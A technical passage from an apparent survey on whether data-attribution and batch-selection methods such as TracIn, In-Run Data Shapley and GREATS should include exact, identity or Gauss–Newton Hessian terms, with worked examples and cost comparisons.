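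The direction of the step also matters. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* reports a correlation of only about 0.11 between scores that assume plain gradient descent and true contributions under Adam. Wang and colleagues had described plain gradient descent as an effective stand-in for Adam in their experiments. The remedy proposed in the Adam paper is still first-order, so the low correlation isn't evidence for including the Hessian. Garima and colleagues had already noted that TracIn's formula must change with the optimizer.

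Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, used the parameter changes that AdamW actually made. To find the moments when a model learns a particular skill, they split the change in each evaluated token's loss among directions of parameter movement. They chose directions in which the overall loss curves steeply, and included a second-order term because they expected it might dominate there.

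Adding the second-order term made little difference. In a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers, the first- and second-order results had an average cosine similarity of 0.99987, where 1 means the same direction. (The paper prints this number under the heading for distance, but its caption and text make clear that it is a similarity.) The groups of tokens found changed slightly. In the best group for carrying a digit, 97.3% of tokens involved a carry with the second-order term, compared with 94.8% without it.

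Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that individual examples probably do not share the dataset's steepest directions, which would make the second-order term tiny for each example. They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a sixtieth of the peak rate in the GPT-2 runs, and estimated the term instead of computing it exactly. Their experiment measured how the loss on one evaluated token curves along the parameter updates from whole batches. It did not measure interactions between training examples, which are the main reason to include curvature when choosing a batch.

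### Conflicting evidence from *GREATS*

The main evidence against dropping the Hessian comes from *GREATS*, whose five authors include all four who wrote *Data Shapley in One Training Run*. *GREATS* also uses GPT-2 small at iteration 3,500 and compares predicted with actual changes in validation loss for sampled subsets of a batch. Adding the exact Hessian interaction improved the correlation, which the paper describes as a "substantial improvement in predictive accuracy". In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, nearly the same comparison showed no notable improvement.

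The data may explain some of the disagreement, since the *GREATS* experiment used OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, instead of the Pile. The formula in the caption of the *GREATS* figure is also a problem, because it subtracts η² g_iᵀHg_j for every ordered pair in the subset, without the factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion. If the second-order expansion is accurate, this doubled correction would leave an error as large as the one from omitting curvature, but with the opposite sign. Either the caption misstates the plotted formula, or the improvement has another cause. The figure is therefore weaker support for the second-order term than it first appears, although the other paper's result doesn't refute it.

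Both papers measure accuracy over sampled subsets, and high average accuracy can hide the mistakes that matter for selection. Suppose a batch contains an example A, an exact copy of A, and an unrelated example B. The first-order gain is 1.00 for A and for its copy, and 0.98 for B. Each example has a self term of 0.02, and the interaction between A and its copy is 0.04.

| Pair chosen | First-order gain | Second-order gain | Overstatement |
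|---|---|---|---|
| A and its copy | 2.00 | 1.92 | 4.2% |
| A and B | 1.98 | 1.94 | 2.1% |

Both errors are under 5%, but selecting by gradient products gives the worse pair. A random batch of 16 from a large corpus will seldom contain near-duplicates, so such mistakes have little effect on the average error. Correlations can also be misleadingly high if the subsets differ in size, because larger subsets tend to have larger predicted and actual gains. A selection method has to choose between subsets of the same size.

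A defender of gradient products can answer that this rarity also limits the harm. If two copies fall in different batches, the later one's score already reflects the earlier update, because TracIn recomputes the validation gradient at every step. TracIn misses only the overlap within a single batch. This defence is good for small random batches but weaker when batches are large or the data contain many similar passages. It is also weaker when a method picks the highest-scoring examples from a batch, because the method will tend to pick the copies together.

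How much duplicates matter also depends on what the scores are for. Garima and colleagues objected to scoring an example by the effect of deleting it, because deleting one of several copies may change almost nothing even if the copies together had a large effect. The high scores that gradient products give to every copy are therefore reasonable for finding the data behind a model's behaviour, though not for choosing the examples in a batch.

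### From one step to a whole run

TracIn sums scores over thousands of steps, so it also sums their errors. These errors do not compound, because each step's score starts from the parameters the run actually reached, but they may not cancel. Where the loss curves upwards along the update, the first-order formula always overstates the gain. Overstating every example's gain by the same 5% would leave the ranking unchanged. But if some examples usually share a batch with similar ones, perhaps because the training data are arranged by source, their scores will be too high throughout the run.

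Even an exact score for every step would leave out how one update changes the effect of later ones. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2025) treats an example's influence as dependent on the training path, and defines it by leaving the example out of a particular run. A test that restores the model after each trial step can't detect that dependence, however closely the predictions match the measured loss.

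## The case for replacing the Hessian with the identity

Setting H = I keeps a penalty for overlap between examples and computes it using only dot products between gradients. The approximation is easiest to defend in data selection, where a developer wants to pick the better half of a batch without slowing training. This requires a good ranking of the candidates, which is possible even when the predicted losses are far off.

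### How *GREATS* builds a batch

The selection algorithm in *GREATS* takes the form of the Hessian as an input, with the options "exact" and "identity". At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It draws a random batch of candidates.
2. It gives each candidate i the starting score η g_i·g_val, the same gradient product that TracIn uses.
3. It moves the candidate with the highest score, j, into the selected set.
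4. It lowers the score of every remaining candidate i by that candidate's interaction with j. Under "exact" it subtracts η² g_iᵀHg_j, and under "identity" it subtracts η² g_i·g_j.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the set has k examples, then updates the model on those examples alone.

The subtractions accumulate, so a candidate's current score is always its two-term marginal gain given the examples already selected. The program never runs a trial update, whereas a greedy search that measured each marginal gain directly would need 100 of them to choose eight examples from sixteen.

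The first pick ignores the Hessian, so the correction can change little in small batches. Wang and colleagues kept half of each batch, and their main fine-tuning runs, on two question-answering benchmarks, used batches of four. The correction could affect only the second of the two picks, and it included just one interaction for each remaining candidate. With batches of 16, which they used for dialogue summaries and for pretraining GPT-2 small, the correction includes seven interactions per candidate by the last of the eight picks.

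### What the identity saves

Under "exact", each pick determines which Hessian-vector product the program needs next. Choosing eight examples would take seven such products, computed one after another, each requiring about as much compute as two gradients. Under "identity", the program needs only the dot products between pairs of candidates, and a batch of 16 has only 120 pairs. The ghost dot-product computes these from vectors the program has already saved for the validation products.

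Wang and colleagues extend the shortcut to LoRA, the fine-tuning method they use for larger models. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W. For an input a and an output gradient b, the gradient for A is the outer product of a and bBᵀ, and the gradient for B is the outer product of aA and b. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then

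(a·a′)(bBᵀ·b′Bᵀ) + (aA·a′A)(b·b′)

so the program still doesn't need to form either gradient.

They timed the method while training GPT-2 small:

| Training method | Examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| *GREATS* with the product shortcut | 71.3 |
| *GREATS* with explicit per-example gradients | 4.2 |

The shortcut makes *GREATS* about 17 times faster, though still about 6% slower than ordinary training. That is about as fast as first-order scoring, so the pairwise products add no noticeable time. The measured throughput presumably counts every candidate example, including those not selected for training. If so, a run that keeps half of each batch trains on only about 36 examples per second, and each example has to improve the model more than it would in ordinary training for *GREATS* to save time overall.

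*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later method for selecting pretraining data, describes the scoring overhead of *GREATS* as potentially substantial. Both accounts may be right, since the overhead depends on the setting. The shortcut's overhead grows with the square of the passage length, and the validation examples take up memory in every batch. *OPUS* compresses the vectors with random projections and reports 4.7% extra computation.

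Using the identity also makes the selection problem easier to solve. The quadratic penalty becomes ½η² times the squared length of the summed gradient, which is never negative. With an exact Hessian that has negative eigenvalues, a method that chooses a weight for each example could increase the predicted gain without limit by increasing the weights. With the identity, finding the best weights for a given set is a convex problem that standard solvers can handle, as Agrawal and colleagues show for their weighted version.

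The penalty doesn't depend on the validation data either, so one table of pairwise products can be reused for any number of validation sets. This also helps when the validation set is tiny, because an exact Hessian computed from so few examples may describe the wider domain poorly. In one experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used two validation examples at a time. But two training examples receive the same penalty for every target task, even if they are redundant for one task and complementary for another.

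### Diagonal dominance and the cited precedents

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the approximation, citing a survey of optimization methods: the Hessian "is often diagonally dominant", especially near a local minimum. A matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least as large as all the other entries in its row combined, ignoring signs.

Even if the Hessian is diagonally dominant, that doesn't justify replacing it with the identity, because its diagonal entries can differ greatly. The Hessian in the worked example has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is diagonally dominant, but its curvature varies by a factor of 100. Equal diagonal entries wouldn't be enough either. The matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) is diagonally dominant and has ones on its diagonal, but its eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1.

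Diagonal dominance is a better argument for keeping the diagonal, which would take only one number per parameter. The trouble is that a general diagonal breaks the product shortcut. If h_jk is the curvature for the weight in row j and column k, a layer's interaction is η² times

Σ_{j,k} h_jk a_j b_k a′_j b′_k

When every h_jk is the same, this separates into (a·a′)(b·b′). It doesn't separate for arbitrary values, so the program would have to form the gradients. A separate constant for each layer would preserve the shortcut, since the program already computes the products layer by layer.

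The condition about being near a minimum also limits the usefulness of this justification. At a minimum of the validation loss, the validation gradient and every candidate's starting score are zero, so the justification is strongest where there is least to gain from selecting data.

*GREATS* cites three precedents for setting H to the identity: K-FAC, MAML and Reptile. MAML is a meta-learning method, which looks for starting parameters from which a model can adapt to a new task in a few gradient steps. If the model adapts with one step of size α, the gradient with respect to the starting parameters is

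(I − αH) ∇L(θ′)

where θ′ are the adapted parameters, L is the loss on new examples from the task, and H is the Hessian of the loss used for adapting. First-order MAML replaces the whole factor (I − αH) with I, which means setting H to zero. Reptile moves the starting parameters towards the adapted ones and computes no second derivatives. In a single-update expansion, the equivalent of either method would be to drop the Hessian, so they are better precedents for TracIn than for an identity correction.

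K-FAC is a precedent for yet another approximation, a structured estimate of curvature that it uses to rescale the gradient. Replacing that estimate with the identity would reduce K-FAC to plain gradient descent, which it is meant to improve on.

Later papers have adopted the approximation but added little support for it. Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection*, use it to judge which of several selection rules is doing best at each stage of training. They say the approximation has shown low error in language models and cite earlier work, apparently *GREATS*. But the accuracy test in *GREATS* uses the Hessian interaction, so it doesn't measure the error from replacing H with I.

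### The missing constant

The identity matrix has no natural scale as a replacement for the Hessian. *GREATS* subtracts the interaction η² g_iᵀHg_j from the first-order gain, and both are changes in loss. Replacing H with the identity turns the interaction into η² g_i·g_j, which is the dot product of the parameter steps ηg_i and ηg_j and doesn't involve the validation loss.

Suppose a developer sums the loss over the tokens of 1,000-token passages instead of averaging it, and divides the learning rate by 1,000 to compensate. Plain gradient descent then takes the same steps. The first-order gains and the exact interactions all become 1,000 times as large, so the ranking doesn't change. The identity correction stays the same, so its weight relative to the gains falls by a factor of 1,000. Switching from averaging to summing could therefore change which examples the program selects.

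LoRA shows the same problem within one model. Doubling every entry of A and halving every entry of B leaves the product AB, and therefore the model's outputs, unchanged. But it divides the curvature along the entries of A by four and multiplies the curvature along the entries of B by four, so the Hessian can't be the identity both before and after the change.

The approximation is therefore a family of matrices, cI, and someone has to choose the constant c. *GREATS* uses c = 1. If the loss has curvature c in every direction, the best learning rate along the validation gradient is 1/c, so c = 1 implies a best learning rate of 1. Wang and colleagues trained with much smaller learning rates, between 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁴.

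For a sum of selected gradients G, the predicted gain under cI is

η G·g_val − ½cη² |G|²

which is greatest at G = g_val/(cη). With c = 1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the predicted gain keeps rising along the validation gradient until G is 50,000 times as long as g_val. Two or eight selected examples are very unlikely to come close. If the program follows the published formula, the identity correction will seldom change a choice unless two candidates have almost equal scores, and *GREATS* will pick nearly the same examples as plain gradient products.

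*Filter-then-Weight* uses a much larger c. Wang and colleagues start from gradient matching, which looks for training examples whose combined gradient G is close to the validation gradient g_val. They minimize |g_val − G|² plus a small penalty on the examples' weights. For plain gradient descent, expanding the square gives the objective above with c = 1/η. At a learning rate of about 10⁻⁴, the penalty on overlap is roughly 10,000 times as strong as with c = 1.

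Wang and colleagues defend the stronger penalty as a regularizer that discourages large combined gradients, which might overfit a noisy validation gradient. Choosing this penalty (c = 1/η) also amounts to assuming that the current learning rate is already the best one for a loss that curves equally in all directions. That is a reasonable guess after tuning the learning rate for plain gradient descent, but less so after tuning it for Adam, because Adam's steps have a different length.

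Adam also complicates the choice of matrix. The filtering stage of *Filter-then-Weight* applies the preconditioner P to the validation gradient but uses unscaled dot products g_i·g_j between training gradients. Under Adam, the true interaction is η² (Pg_i)ᵀH(Pg_j), which is proportional to g_i·g_j if H is proportional to P⁻². Since P divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of its recent average squared value, P⁻² is roughly a diagonal matrix of those averages. The method therefore assumes more curvature for parameters whose gradients have been large. This is not the identity approximation for Adam's steps, though it may be a better guess than equal curvature everywhere.

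### The duplicate example under the identity

The worked example shows how much the constant c matters. With example 1 already in the set and a learning rate of 0.05, the next pick is between its exact duplicate, which starts with a score of 2.00, and example 3, which starts with 1.65. Using cI as the Hessian lowers the duplicate's score by 0.04c but leaves example 3's score unchanged, because example 3's gradient is orthogonal to example 1's.

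| Matrix used for H | Score of duplicate | Score of example 3 | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.00 | 1.65 | Duplicate |
| I | 1.96 | 1.65 | Duplicate |
| 5.05 I (mean eigenvalue) | 1.80 | 1.65 | Duplicate |
| 20 I (c = 1/η) | 1.20 | 1.65 | Example 3 |
| Exact H | 1.60 | 1.65 | Example 3 |

Example 3 is the better choice, with a true marginal gain of 1.514 against 1.4 for the duplicate. The identity lowers the duplicate's score by only 2%, a tenth of the correct interaction, so the duplicate still scores higher. The choice is right only if c exceeds 8.75. Setting c to the average curvature, the mean of the two eigenvalues, gives only 5.05. This is too small because the duplicate's gradient lies entirely along the steep direction, where the curvature is higher than average.

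A large constant causes the opposite error in the flat direction. Suppose the batch also contains a copy of example 3, and examples 1 and 3 are already in the set. Adding the copy would give a gain of about 1.24. With I, its score falls by 2.72 to −1.07, so the program would rank it below an example that had no effect. At c = 8.75, its score would be about −22. The correct constant is 10 for the copy of example 1 and 0.1 for the copy of example 3, so no single value is close to both.

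Adding the self term back makes the selection worse. Under the identity, this term depends only on the length of the gradient, and example 3 has a long gradient. Including the term lowers the score of example 3 from 1.65 to about 0.29 and leaves the duplicate at 1.94. Increasing c then widens the gap, so no positive constant gives the right choice. *GREATS* leaves out the self term, so it doesn't penalize examples merely for having long gradients in flat directions, but interactions between different examples with long gradients can still be far too large.

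### What the identity preserves

For any positive c, the penalty lowers the score of an exact copy of a selected example, and lowers it further as more copies are selected. An example whose gradient is orthogonal to every selected gradient receives no penalty. If a duplicate and an orthogonal example start with equal scores, the orthogonal one therefore ranks higher, which is the right choice wherever the validation loss curves upwards along the duplicate's gradient. Plain gradient products would leave the two tied. A larger c allows the penalty to overcome a larger difference in starting scores.

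The identity doesn't restore the guarantee for greedy selection, because a pair with opposed gradients still has a negative interaction. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues acknowledged on the paper's review forum that *GREATS* is not an instance of submodular maximization. Agrawal and colleagues propose a weighted version that has a guarantee, but the guarantee becomes weak when examples are nearly redundant, which is the case the penalty is meant to handle. If all the gradients have the same length and two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.99, the guaranteed share of the best possible value is at most about 0.01%. The method may do far better in practice.

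*GREATS* and its appendices don't compare batches selected with "exact" and with "identity". The nearest evidence is in *Filter-then-Weight*, where Wang and colleagues derived a version of their method that uses K-FAC instead of the identity and found in preliminary experiments that it did no better on their benchmarks. This gives some support for using the identity, although they report no figures. Their identity is also scaled by 1/η, so the result can't show that the unscaled correction in *GREATS* is large enough to matter.

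## The case for computing the Hessian term exactly

The exact Hessian gives the right curvature in every direction, which a multiple of the identity can't do because it assigns the same curvature to all of them. A scoring method needs only Hessian-vector products, not the full matrix, so the case for using the exact Hessian depends on how many products the method needs and how much compute each one takes.

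The case for computing the term exactly also depends on how much curvature there is to correct for. In gradient descent on a full training set, the largest eigenvalue of the training Hessian tends to rise until it hovers near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This regime is called the edge of stability. At that value, the quadratic part of the expansion cancels the first-order gain along the steepest direction. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a version of this regime, adapted to random batches and Adam-type optimizers, was common in pretraining runs of language models with up to 787 million parameters. It disappeared when the learning rate or the batch was small enough. If the validation loss has the same steep directions, gradient products will give high scores to pushes that barely lower that loss. The GPT-2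 runs in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* used batches of only 16 passages, so they may have been outside the regime, which would help to explain why the second-order term made so little difference there.

### Hessian-vector products

The dot product of the validation gradient with a fixed vector v is a single number. It changes as the parameters change, because g_val does, and its gradient is the product we want:

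∇(g_val·v) = Hv

In the worked example, g_val is (10w₁, 0.1w₂) and the three training gradients add up to v = (8, 33). The dot product of g_val and v is 80w₁ + 3.3w₂, and differentiating it gives (80, 3.3), which is Hv. The program has to hold v constant during this step, because the training gradients also depend on the parameters and differentiating them too would give a different answer.

*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) gives another way to compute the same vector, Hv. It defines an operator that takes any quantity in the network and returns the rate at which it changes as the parameters move along v. Applying this operator to each equation in the ordinary gradient computation produces the gradient's rate of change along v, which is Hv. The result is exact apart from rounding and takes about as much computation as a gradient.

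Current software usually runs a second backward pass through the first one, which takes somewhat more computation. Cai and colleagues counted the matrix multiplications for one linear layer. The forward pass takes one and the ordinary backward pass takes two, so a gradient takes three. The second backward pass adds six, for a total of nine, or about three times the computation of a gradient. An attribution method needs the validation gradient anyway, so the second backward pass adds only six multiplications to what it already does.

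Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) remark in *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* that practitioners often consider these products too demanding to compute, although in theory each takes the same order of magnitude of computation as a gradient. Both views can be reasonable, because the total computation depends on whether a method needs one product per update or many.

### How many products each method needs

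Second-order Shapley scores need only one product per update, since HΣ_j g_j is the same for every example.

Greedy selection with the exact Hessian needs one Hessian-vector product after each pick except the last. Computing Hg_i for all the candidates in advance would avoid the wait between picks, but it would take more products in total.

Leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the gain would drop without each example, take even more computation. Their second-order formula includes each example's self term, g_iᵀHg_i. The program can't compute this term from HΣ_j g_j alone, so it needs one Hessian-vector product per example.

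The table counts matrix multiplications for choosing eight candidates from a batch of 16, using five validation examples. Ordinary training on all 16 takes 48 multiplications per layer. Scoring by gradient products adds 15 for the validation gradient, and each Hessian-vector product adds 30 more. The count excludes the dot products.

| Method | Hessian-vector products | Cost relative to ordinary training |
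|---|---|---|
| Gradient products | 0 | 1.3 |
| Second-order Shapley scores | 1 | 1.9 |
| Greedy selection, exact Hessian | 7 | 5.7 |
| Second-order leave-one-out scores | 16 | 11.3 |

This difference probably explains why two papers with four authors in common treat the Hessian differently. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* needs one Hessian-gradient product per update and computes it exactly. *GREATS* would need seven to choose eight examples, and uses the identity instead. Agrawal and colleagues also say they use the identity because the Hessian-gradient product takes a lot of computation. The choice in *GREATS* is therefore weak evidence that the identity is accurate.

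The second backward pass runs through only the validation examples, because H is the Hessian of the validation loss. The compute it needs therefore depends on the number of validation examples. With one instead of five, the same count gives 1.2 times the compute of ordinary training for the Shapley scores and about 1.9 times for greedy selection. Exact greedy selection could thus be practical for a developer with very little validation data, if the software came close to the theoretical count.

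### The gradient-Hessian-gradient product

A standard Hessian-vector product returns a vector with one entry per parameter, and the next step requires taking that vector's dot product with every training gradient. Forming those gradients one at a time is slow, and the ghost dot-product avoids doing so. Wang and colleagues extended the ghost dot-product to the second-order term in an appendix to *Data Shapley in One Training Run*.

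The idea is easiest to see through the product rule. In a linear layer, the validation example's gradient is the outer product of its input a′ and its output gradient b′. If the parameters move along v, both of these vectors change. Let ȧ and ḃ be their rates of change. The layer's part of Hv is then the outer product of ȧ and b′ plus the outer product of a′ and ḃ. A training example's gradient in the same layer is the outer product of its own a and b, so the layer contributes

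(a·ȧ)(b·b′) + (a·a′)(b·ḃ)

to g_iᵀHv. Adding this up over the layers gives the whole product, without forming any gradient or any part of the Hessian. The program already has a·a′ and b·b′ from the first-order scores.

A network with one weight in each of two layers illustrates the rule. Its input is 1, its output is w₁w₂, and its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 5)². At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the two layers have inputs 1 and 2 and output gradients 3 and 1. If w₁ increases at rate 1 while w₂ stays fixed, the second layer's input also increases at rate 1, and the output gradients increase at rates 9 and 3. The first layer's part of Hv is 0 × 3 + 1 × 9 = 9, and the second layer's is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. Differentiating the loss directly gives the same two numbers.

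To get ḃ, Wang and colleagues take v to be the sum of the batch's gradients, write its dot product with the validation gradient as a sum over layers, hold the training vectors constant, and run a second backward pass from that sum. The pass returns ḃ for every layer. They compute the part that involves ȧ by carrying the training examples' output gradients forwards from each layer to the later ones. (Their printed formula for this part omits a factor, the dot product of the training and validation inputs at the earlier layer.)

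Their derivation assumes that only an elementwise activation function separates one linear layer from the next. A transformer, the type of network used for GPT-2 and most other language models, also has attention, normalization and skip connections between its linear layers. The forward-carried part must pass through these too, which makes the method harder to implement than it looks from the formula.

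Wang and colleagues timed the technique on GPT-2 small with a single 80 GB A100 GPU, averaging over five runs. Training with second-order scores took about twice as long as ordinary training and was over 30 times faster than the direct implementation. Their full training run took about four days, so computing exact scores at every step would add about four more. That is practical for a study of one small model, but few developers would accept it as a permanent part of pretraining.

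### Attention, memory and sharding

The count of multiplications leaves out attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token in a passage to the others. For a passage of N tokens, attention computes an N × N table. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention compute this table in small tiles within a single GPU program, called a fused kernel, and recompute the tiles during the backward pass instead of storing the whole table.

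Fused kernels come with a hand-written backward pass, which the software usually can't differentiate again. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *FlashBoB*, report that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's built-in attention function supports a second backward pass. A program that needs one must fall back on the standard implementation, which stores the tables. On one attention layer with a batch of four, that implementation took 266 milliseconds to compute the second derivatives at 4,096 tokens and ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte A100 at 8,192. FlashBoB, their fused kernel for the second backward pass, took 26 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens and still ran at 262,144.

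Falling back to standard attention can also slow down the rest of training, if the program uses the same attention code throughout. Givans and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with Sophia-H, an optimizer that estimates the Hessian's diagonal from Hessian-vector products every few steps. With standard attention throughout, each step took about 4.9 seconds, excluding the Hessian estimates, compared with 2.3 seconds when fused attention was available. A similar slowdown may explain part of the doubling that Wang and colleagues measured. Computing their first-order scores slowed training by less than 10%, which suggests that they used few validation examples. If so, the second pass should have added little arithmetic.

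A developer can avoid that penalty by using fused attention for ordinary steps and the standard version only for second derivatives. Givans and colleagues compared this arrangement with *FlashBoB*, using eight A100s to train on a billion tokens:

| Hessian estimate | Fused and standard attention | *FlashBoB* |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 steps | 0.77 hours | 0.63 hours |
| Every 5 steps | 1.12 hours | 0.79 hours |
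| Every 2 steps | 2.11 hours | 1.24 hours |

The *FlashBoB* times imply that each estimate took about 2.9 seconds and an ordinary step about 0.9. If each estimate used the full batch, the ratio agrees with the factor of three from Cai and colleagues. Attribution would need a Hessian-vector product at every step, but only on the validation examples.

Memory is often a tighter limit than time. An ordinary backward pass can discard each layer's activations after using them, but a second backward pass needs them again, along with intermediate results from the first. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, Givans and colleagues measured 152.5 GiB for a complete second-order step on one passage of 4,096 tokens with standard attention. *FlashBoB* reduced this to 39.8 GiB. Earlier, *GradMem* (2026), which stores text in a model's memory by gradient descent, used a custom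 implementation to cut peak memory from about 60 to 30 gigabytes at 1,024 tokens. Better attention code can't remove the other layers' activations, which take up most of the memory for short passages.

Hessian-vector products are also harder to compute for large models, whose parameters are split, or sharded, across many processors. According to Bu and Xu, the widely used systems DeepSpeed, Megatron and FSDP don't support these products because the second pass interferes with communication between processors.

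Finite differences, the method that Granziol and Juarev used, need only ordinary gradients, so they avoid both the missing kernels and the sharding problem. Rounding errors dominate if the parameter shift is too small, and the curvature changes over the shift if it is too large. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, chooses the shift from a range in which neighbouring sizes give nearly the same answer. It compares finite differences of the fused kernel's gradient with exact products computed using standard attention. A developer could run the same check on a few training steps before trusting second-order scores from a long run.

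### Using the validation gradient after the update

Second-order Shapley scores have a cheaper route, because the vector they require is H times a step that training takes anyway. The update moves the parameters by −ηΣ_j g_j, so it changes the validation gradient by about

g_val(θ′) − g_val(θ) ≈ −ηH Σ_j g_j

*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an exact version for a general loss: the change in the gradient is the step multiplied by the average Hessian along it. Solving for HΣ_j g_j and substituting it into the Shapley formula gives

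φ_i ≈ η g_i · ½[g_val(θ) + g_val(θ′)]

The second-order score is therefore η times the dot product of the example's gradient with the average of the validation gradients before and after the update. In the worked example, the two validation gradients are (10, 1) and (6, 0.835). Their average is the midpoint gradient, (8, 0.9175), so the scores are the same as before.

This calculation needs no second derivatives, so it works with fused attention and sharded models. It also needs no extra gradient if the validation examples stay the same throughout training, because the validation gradient after one update is also the gradient before the next, which first-order scoring computes anyway. The program must keep the training batch's saved vectors in memory until that gradient is available. If the program draws new validation examples at each step, the next step's gradient is for a different loss,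 so it must compute another gradient after the update on the earlier examples.

The average is also slightly more accurate than the second-order expansion in most cases, because the later gradient reflects curvature along the whole step, while the exact Hessian describes curvature only at the starting point. Both are exact for a quadratic loss. For other losses, when the step is short, the leading error in the sum of the averaged scores is half the size of the expansion's and has the opposite sign.

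The closest published methods divide the change in loss among things other than training examples. *LCA* (Loss Change Allocation, 2019) divides it among the model's parameters. It replaces the gradient at the start of a step with an average of the gradients at the start, middle and end, weighted 1, 4 and 1. If the predicted change in loss is still off by 0.001 or more, it halves the intervals and computes more gradients. The same average could be used to score training examples, and would bring their total closer to the measured gain, but it would require at least one more validation gradient per step. The individual scores would also no longer be exactly Shapley values beyond second order.

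*A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) uses the full integral of the gradient along a step to divide a loss change among parts of an optimizer's update. Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate the curvature of the loss for individual evaluated tokens. They take the whole dataset's curvature in a given direction and scale it by how much the token's gradient in that direction changed over the step, relative to the change in the dataset's gradient. They do this for the examples whose loss they study, but don't assign credit to the examples in the training batch.

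The averaging argument holds for any update that is a sum of one part per example, not only for plain gradient descent. Each part replaces −ηg_i, and reversing the sign gives a gain. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* derives such parts for its first-order scores, so averaging the validation gradients would be a natural way to add curvature. The original ghost dot-product doesn't apply there because the parts are no longer raw gradients.

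The main limitation is that the later gradient can be computed only after the update, so it can score a batch but can't help choose one. A greedy method could make a trial update for each partial set and compute the validation gradient there. This is the gradient of the "virtual model" that *GREATS* approximates. In the setting of the table above, training with seven trial gradients would take 3.5 times as much compute as ordinary training, compared with 5.7 times for seven Hessian-vector products. The 3.5 figure excludes the work of building the trial updates.

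### Using forward passes alone

Bu and Xu choose learning rates by fitting a parabola to the loss at three points along the step, which doesn't require even the extra gradient. Each of the two extra forward passes takes one matrix multiplication per layer, instead of the three needed for a gradient, and doesn't have to store activations, so they add little overhead. Bu and Xu also refit the parabola only about every eight steps, which reduces the average overhead further.

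The same fit works for the validation loss. In the worked example, that loss is 10 at the current parameters, about 5.286 after the full update and about 16.586 after an equal step in the opposite direction. Half the difference between the last two losses is 5.65, the batch's first-order gain. Their sum minus twice the current loss is 1.872, and half of that, 0.936, is the batch's whole curvature correction. The predicted gain is 5.65 − 0.936, or about 4.714, which matches the true value.

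A developer could check whether curvature matters at a given step, using little compute, by tracking the second-order correction as a percentage of the first-order gain during training. They could then compute exact scores only when the percentage is large. A low percentage doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, though, because positive and negative corrections for different examples can cancel in the total.

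The fit can't divide the correction among the examples. The true shares are 0.4 for each copy and about 0.136 for example 3, but any shares that add up to 0.936 would produce the same parabola. Dividing the correction in proportion to the first-order scores would multiply every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

Further forward passes can recover the individual scores. Each example's Shapley score is the difference between two validation losses, both measured from the parameters halfway through the update: the loss after moving by +½ηg_i minus the loss after moving by −½ηg_i. Example 1's score is 1.6. But a batch of 16 would need 32 forward passes and all 16 gradients computed explicitly, while one extra validation gradient gives every score. Each score would also be a small difference between two nearly equal losses, which makes it especially sensitive to rounding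 error.

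## The case for structured approximations of curvature

A structured approximation is a compromise between the identity and the exact Hessian. It keeps the main differences in curvature between directions and is small enough to store and reuse. The choice of approximation also depends on the optimizer, because Adam and Muon reshape each gradient before taking a step, which changes the assumption we make when we use the identity.

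### The Gauss–Newton matrix

The parameters determine a network's outputs, and the outputs determine its loss. Differentiating the loss on a validation example twice therefore gives two parts:

H = JᵀQJ + Σ_k r_k ∇²f_k

The Gauss–Newton matrix is JᵀQJ, averaged over the validation examples. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and Q is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out the network's own curvature, which enters the full Hessian through the sum Σₖ r_k ∇²f_k, averaged over the same examples. Here r_k is the derivative of the loss with respect to output f_k, and ∇²f_k is the matrix of that output's second derivatives with respect to the parameters.

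For a squared loss with one output, Q is 1 and the matrix is the average of JᵀJ. *TPV* (Arpit, 2026) uses this average to estimate how much small parameter changes alter a trained model's predictions, and notes that the average does not equal the Hessian in general.

The two-weight network from the previous section has output w₁w₂ and loss ½(w₁w₂ − 5)². At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, its Jacobian is (3, 2). The Gauss–Newton matrix has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4), while the Hessian has rows (9, 7) and (7, 4). Their off-diagonal entries differ by 1 because the output is 1 above its target. If the target were 6, the two matrices would be equal. If it were 20, the Hessian would have a negative eigenvalue, as it does with a target of 5, but the Gauss–Newton matrix would stay the same because for a squared loss it doesn't depend on the target.

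The approximation is therefore good when the model fits the validation data closely, or when the network is nearly linear in its parameters. A language model can't fit text perfectly, since many words could come next. But if its probabilities match the true frequencies in each context, the slopes r_k average to zero, so the missing part averages out over a large validation set, though only slightly over five or ten examples.

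With the usual losses, the Gauss–Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues. It can't represent the negative curvature that Granziol measured, and a second copy of an example never gets a bonus. It also gives the interaction term a clear meaning:

η² g_iᵀJᵀQJg_j = (ηJg_i)ᵀQ(ηJg_j)

The vector ηJg_i is, up to sign, the change that example i's step makes to the validation outputs. Two examples are redundant if they change these outputs in the same way, whereas replacing the Hessian with the identity treats them as redundant if they move the parameters in the same way, whether or not those parameters affect the outputs.

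### Diagonal, K-FAC and EK-FAC

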